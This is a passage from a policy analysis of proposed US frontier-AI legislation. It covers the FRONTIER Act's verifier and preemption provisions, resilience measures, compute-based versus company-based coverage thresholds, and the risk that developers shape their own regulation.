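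The last stage might never start, because the largest developers would need an independent verifier only after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take on the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that. The European Commission's original proposal to delay its rules for high-risk AI also made their start depend on tools being ready, but it included dates when the rules would apply even if the tools weren't ready. Congress could add a similar date to the bill.

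Even with a date, a verifier would have the difficult job of judging whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The EPA lost its asbestos case partly over a calculation of this kind, even though it had over a hundred studies to work from.

Khan had warned that, under OpenAI's blueprint, Congress might override state laws before the federal system worked. The FRONTIER Act could create such a gap. California already requires large developers to publish safety policies, while the federal duty would begin a year after the bill became law. The gap may be smaller than it looks. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that California's existing law is not new. Developers would also have to report on each new model from the start.

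Anthropic and ARI would both let federal law preempt state law only if the federal law is strong, and only on the narrow subjects it covers. Anthropic says the federal rules must at least match the strongest measures in its framework, and ARI sets its own minimum conditions. The simplest way to avoid a gap would be for each state duty to lapse on the day its federal replacement takes effect.

The bill is unlikely to pass this year. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects the next Congress to want heavier regulation but to face a possible presidential veto, and hopes for a light-touch compromise.

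State politics may also lead legislators to begin with disclosure, whatever they think of the argument for it, because it is what they can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that modest state bills that matched what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

### Preparing before regulating

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI give a more deliberate reason for introducing strict rules later. Under the approach they call "radical optionality", governments would invest heavily now in information and expertise so that they could act quickly and competently once they knew what was needed. A government that simply waits may have no staff who can interpret test results.

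Optionality is a good standard for judging the other plans. Reporting duties, rights of access and a trained staff are useful under almost any later policy. Preemption removes options because it stops states from trying anything else. The three-year limit in the June draft would have restored those options automatically, while the FRONTIER Act has no end date. Optionality's weakness is that an option has value only if somebody uses it in time. A government could spend years collecting reports and then find that the companies had become too powerful to regulate, or that the first clear evidence was a catastrophe.

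Another approach is to make society harder to damage. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

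Anthropic agrees with them about resilience, which takes up half of its framework, even though Amodei expects much faster change than they do. Anthropic wants companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, and governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. To prepare for cyberattacks, it proposes a reserve of spare equipment for power and water systems, and enough staff to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today, each within a week.

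Resilience measures such as respirators largely avoid the measurement problem. Nobody knows exactly how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, but a respirator works regardless, and it would also help in a natural epidemic. The risk of biological weapons is therefore hard to oversee by testing models but much easier to prepare for. Resilience also helps against the misuse of models that no overseer has tested, including ones whose weights anyone can download.

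Most of this work would fall to health agencies, utilities and software maintainers, so it would take few people away from model testing, though it would compete with testing for money. It cannot replace testing altogether. Anthropic admits that ideas for resilience against loss of control are much less developed, and Khan points out that defence may not keep up with attack in parts of biology.

### Choosing a trigger

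Every proposal also needs a rule for which models or companies it covers, and setting that rule involves the same choice between risk and tractability on a smaller scale. Legislators want to cover dangerous models, but danger is hard to measure. The computing power used to train a model is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The main proposals combine it with company size.

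| Proposal | Computing power used in training | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |

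Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed the weakness of training compute as a measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Better algorithms have contributed more than additional computing to models' recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the amount used is some guide to which companies matter, though a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

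If Kaplan and the bill count operations in the same way, most of this year's Claude models would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The Act would cover Anthropic if the company had trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to assess and report on models and the emergency orders would apply only to models above it. The preemption clause applies to AI models of any size, so a highly capable model below the threshold could be exempt from the federal rules on catastrophic risk while states were barred from imposing their own.

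The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Kaplan's evidence suggests that the main problem will be capable models falling below the threshold as they come to need less computing, rather than ordinary models growing past it. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and would soon fall below even Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic expects this and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later.

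A capability threshold would be closer to what legislators care about, but the problems with capability tests would also affect it. The overseer would not know whether a model was covered until somebody had tested it, and the developer might dispute the result. Such a threshold would work better for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Accountants can measure this spending, and it does not depend on how efficiently a company trains any one model. The rules could also cover company-wide risks, such as poor security or careless use of an unreleased model by staff.

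A company trigger would miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a stronger model's outputs. But a large developer will usually have reached the same ability first, so an overseer of the large developers would have some warning. For a new overseer with few staff, a company trigger seems the best place to start, with capability tests added for the risks that have them. The same reasoning underlies Brundage's preference for the 7th most capable company over the 70th. The FRONTIER Act could adopt a company trigger by dropping the requirement that a developer's model exceed 10^26 operations.

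### The developers' interests

OpenAI and Anthropic would be subject to the laws they propose, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial money to support its plan. Critics of such proposals worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulator to suit itself. Companies can gain from rules that they already follow and their competitors do not. Anthropic publishes risk reports and has let METR review them, so it would have to change relatively little to comply with a law that required both.

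Khan argues more specifically that OpenAI defines safety as preventing catastrophes, which leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, the harms behind most AI regulation and most of the continuing costs for a company that sells AI products. Its blueprint would also make a growing startup pay for audits and evaluations just as it reached the frontier. OpenAI replies that focusing narrowly on the most serious risks spares startups and avoids locking in today's industry structure. But it does not say where the threshold would be, so nobody can check this claim.

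At IFP's estimate of staff costs, METR's eleven-week study would have cost less than $200,000, or 0.02% of the $1 billion in annual research spending at which Anthropic's rules could begin to apply. An evaluation fee of that size would not keep anyone out of the market, although a delayed release might cost far more. Anthropic's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own models, which self-interest alone does not easily explain. Anthropic may still prefer a power limited by courts and fixed grounds to the one the government used against it two days after the framework came out.

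The more lasting danger is that developers could shape the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of self-improving AI, using data the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, however neutral the law may be. CAISI cannot exclude the companies, because they have most of the expertise. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final decision to the public body. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot pick a lenient reviewer. But random assignment requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and there are currently very few.
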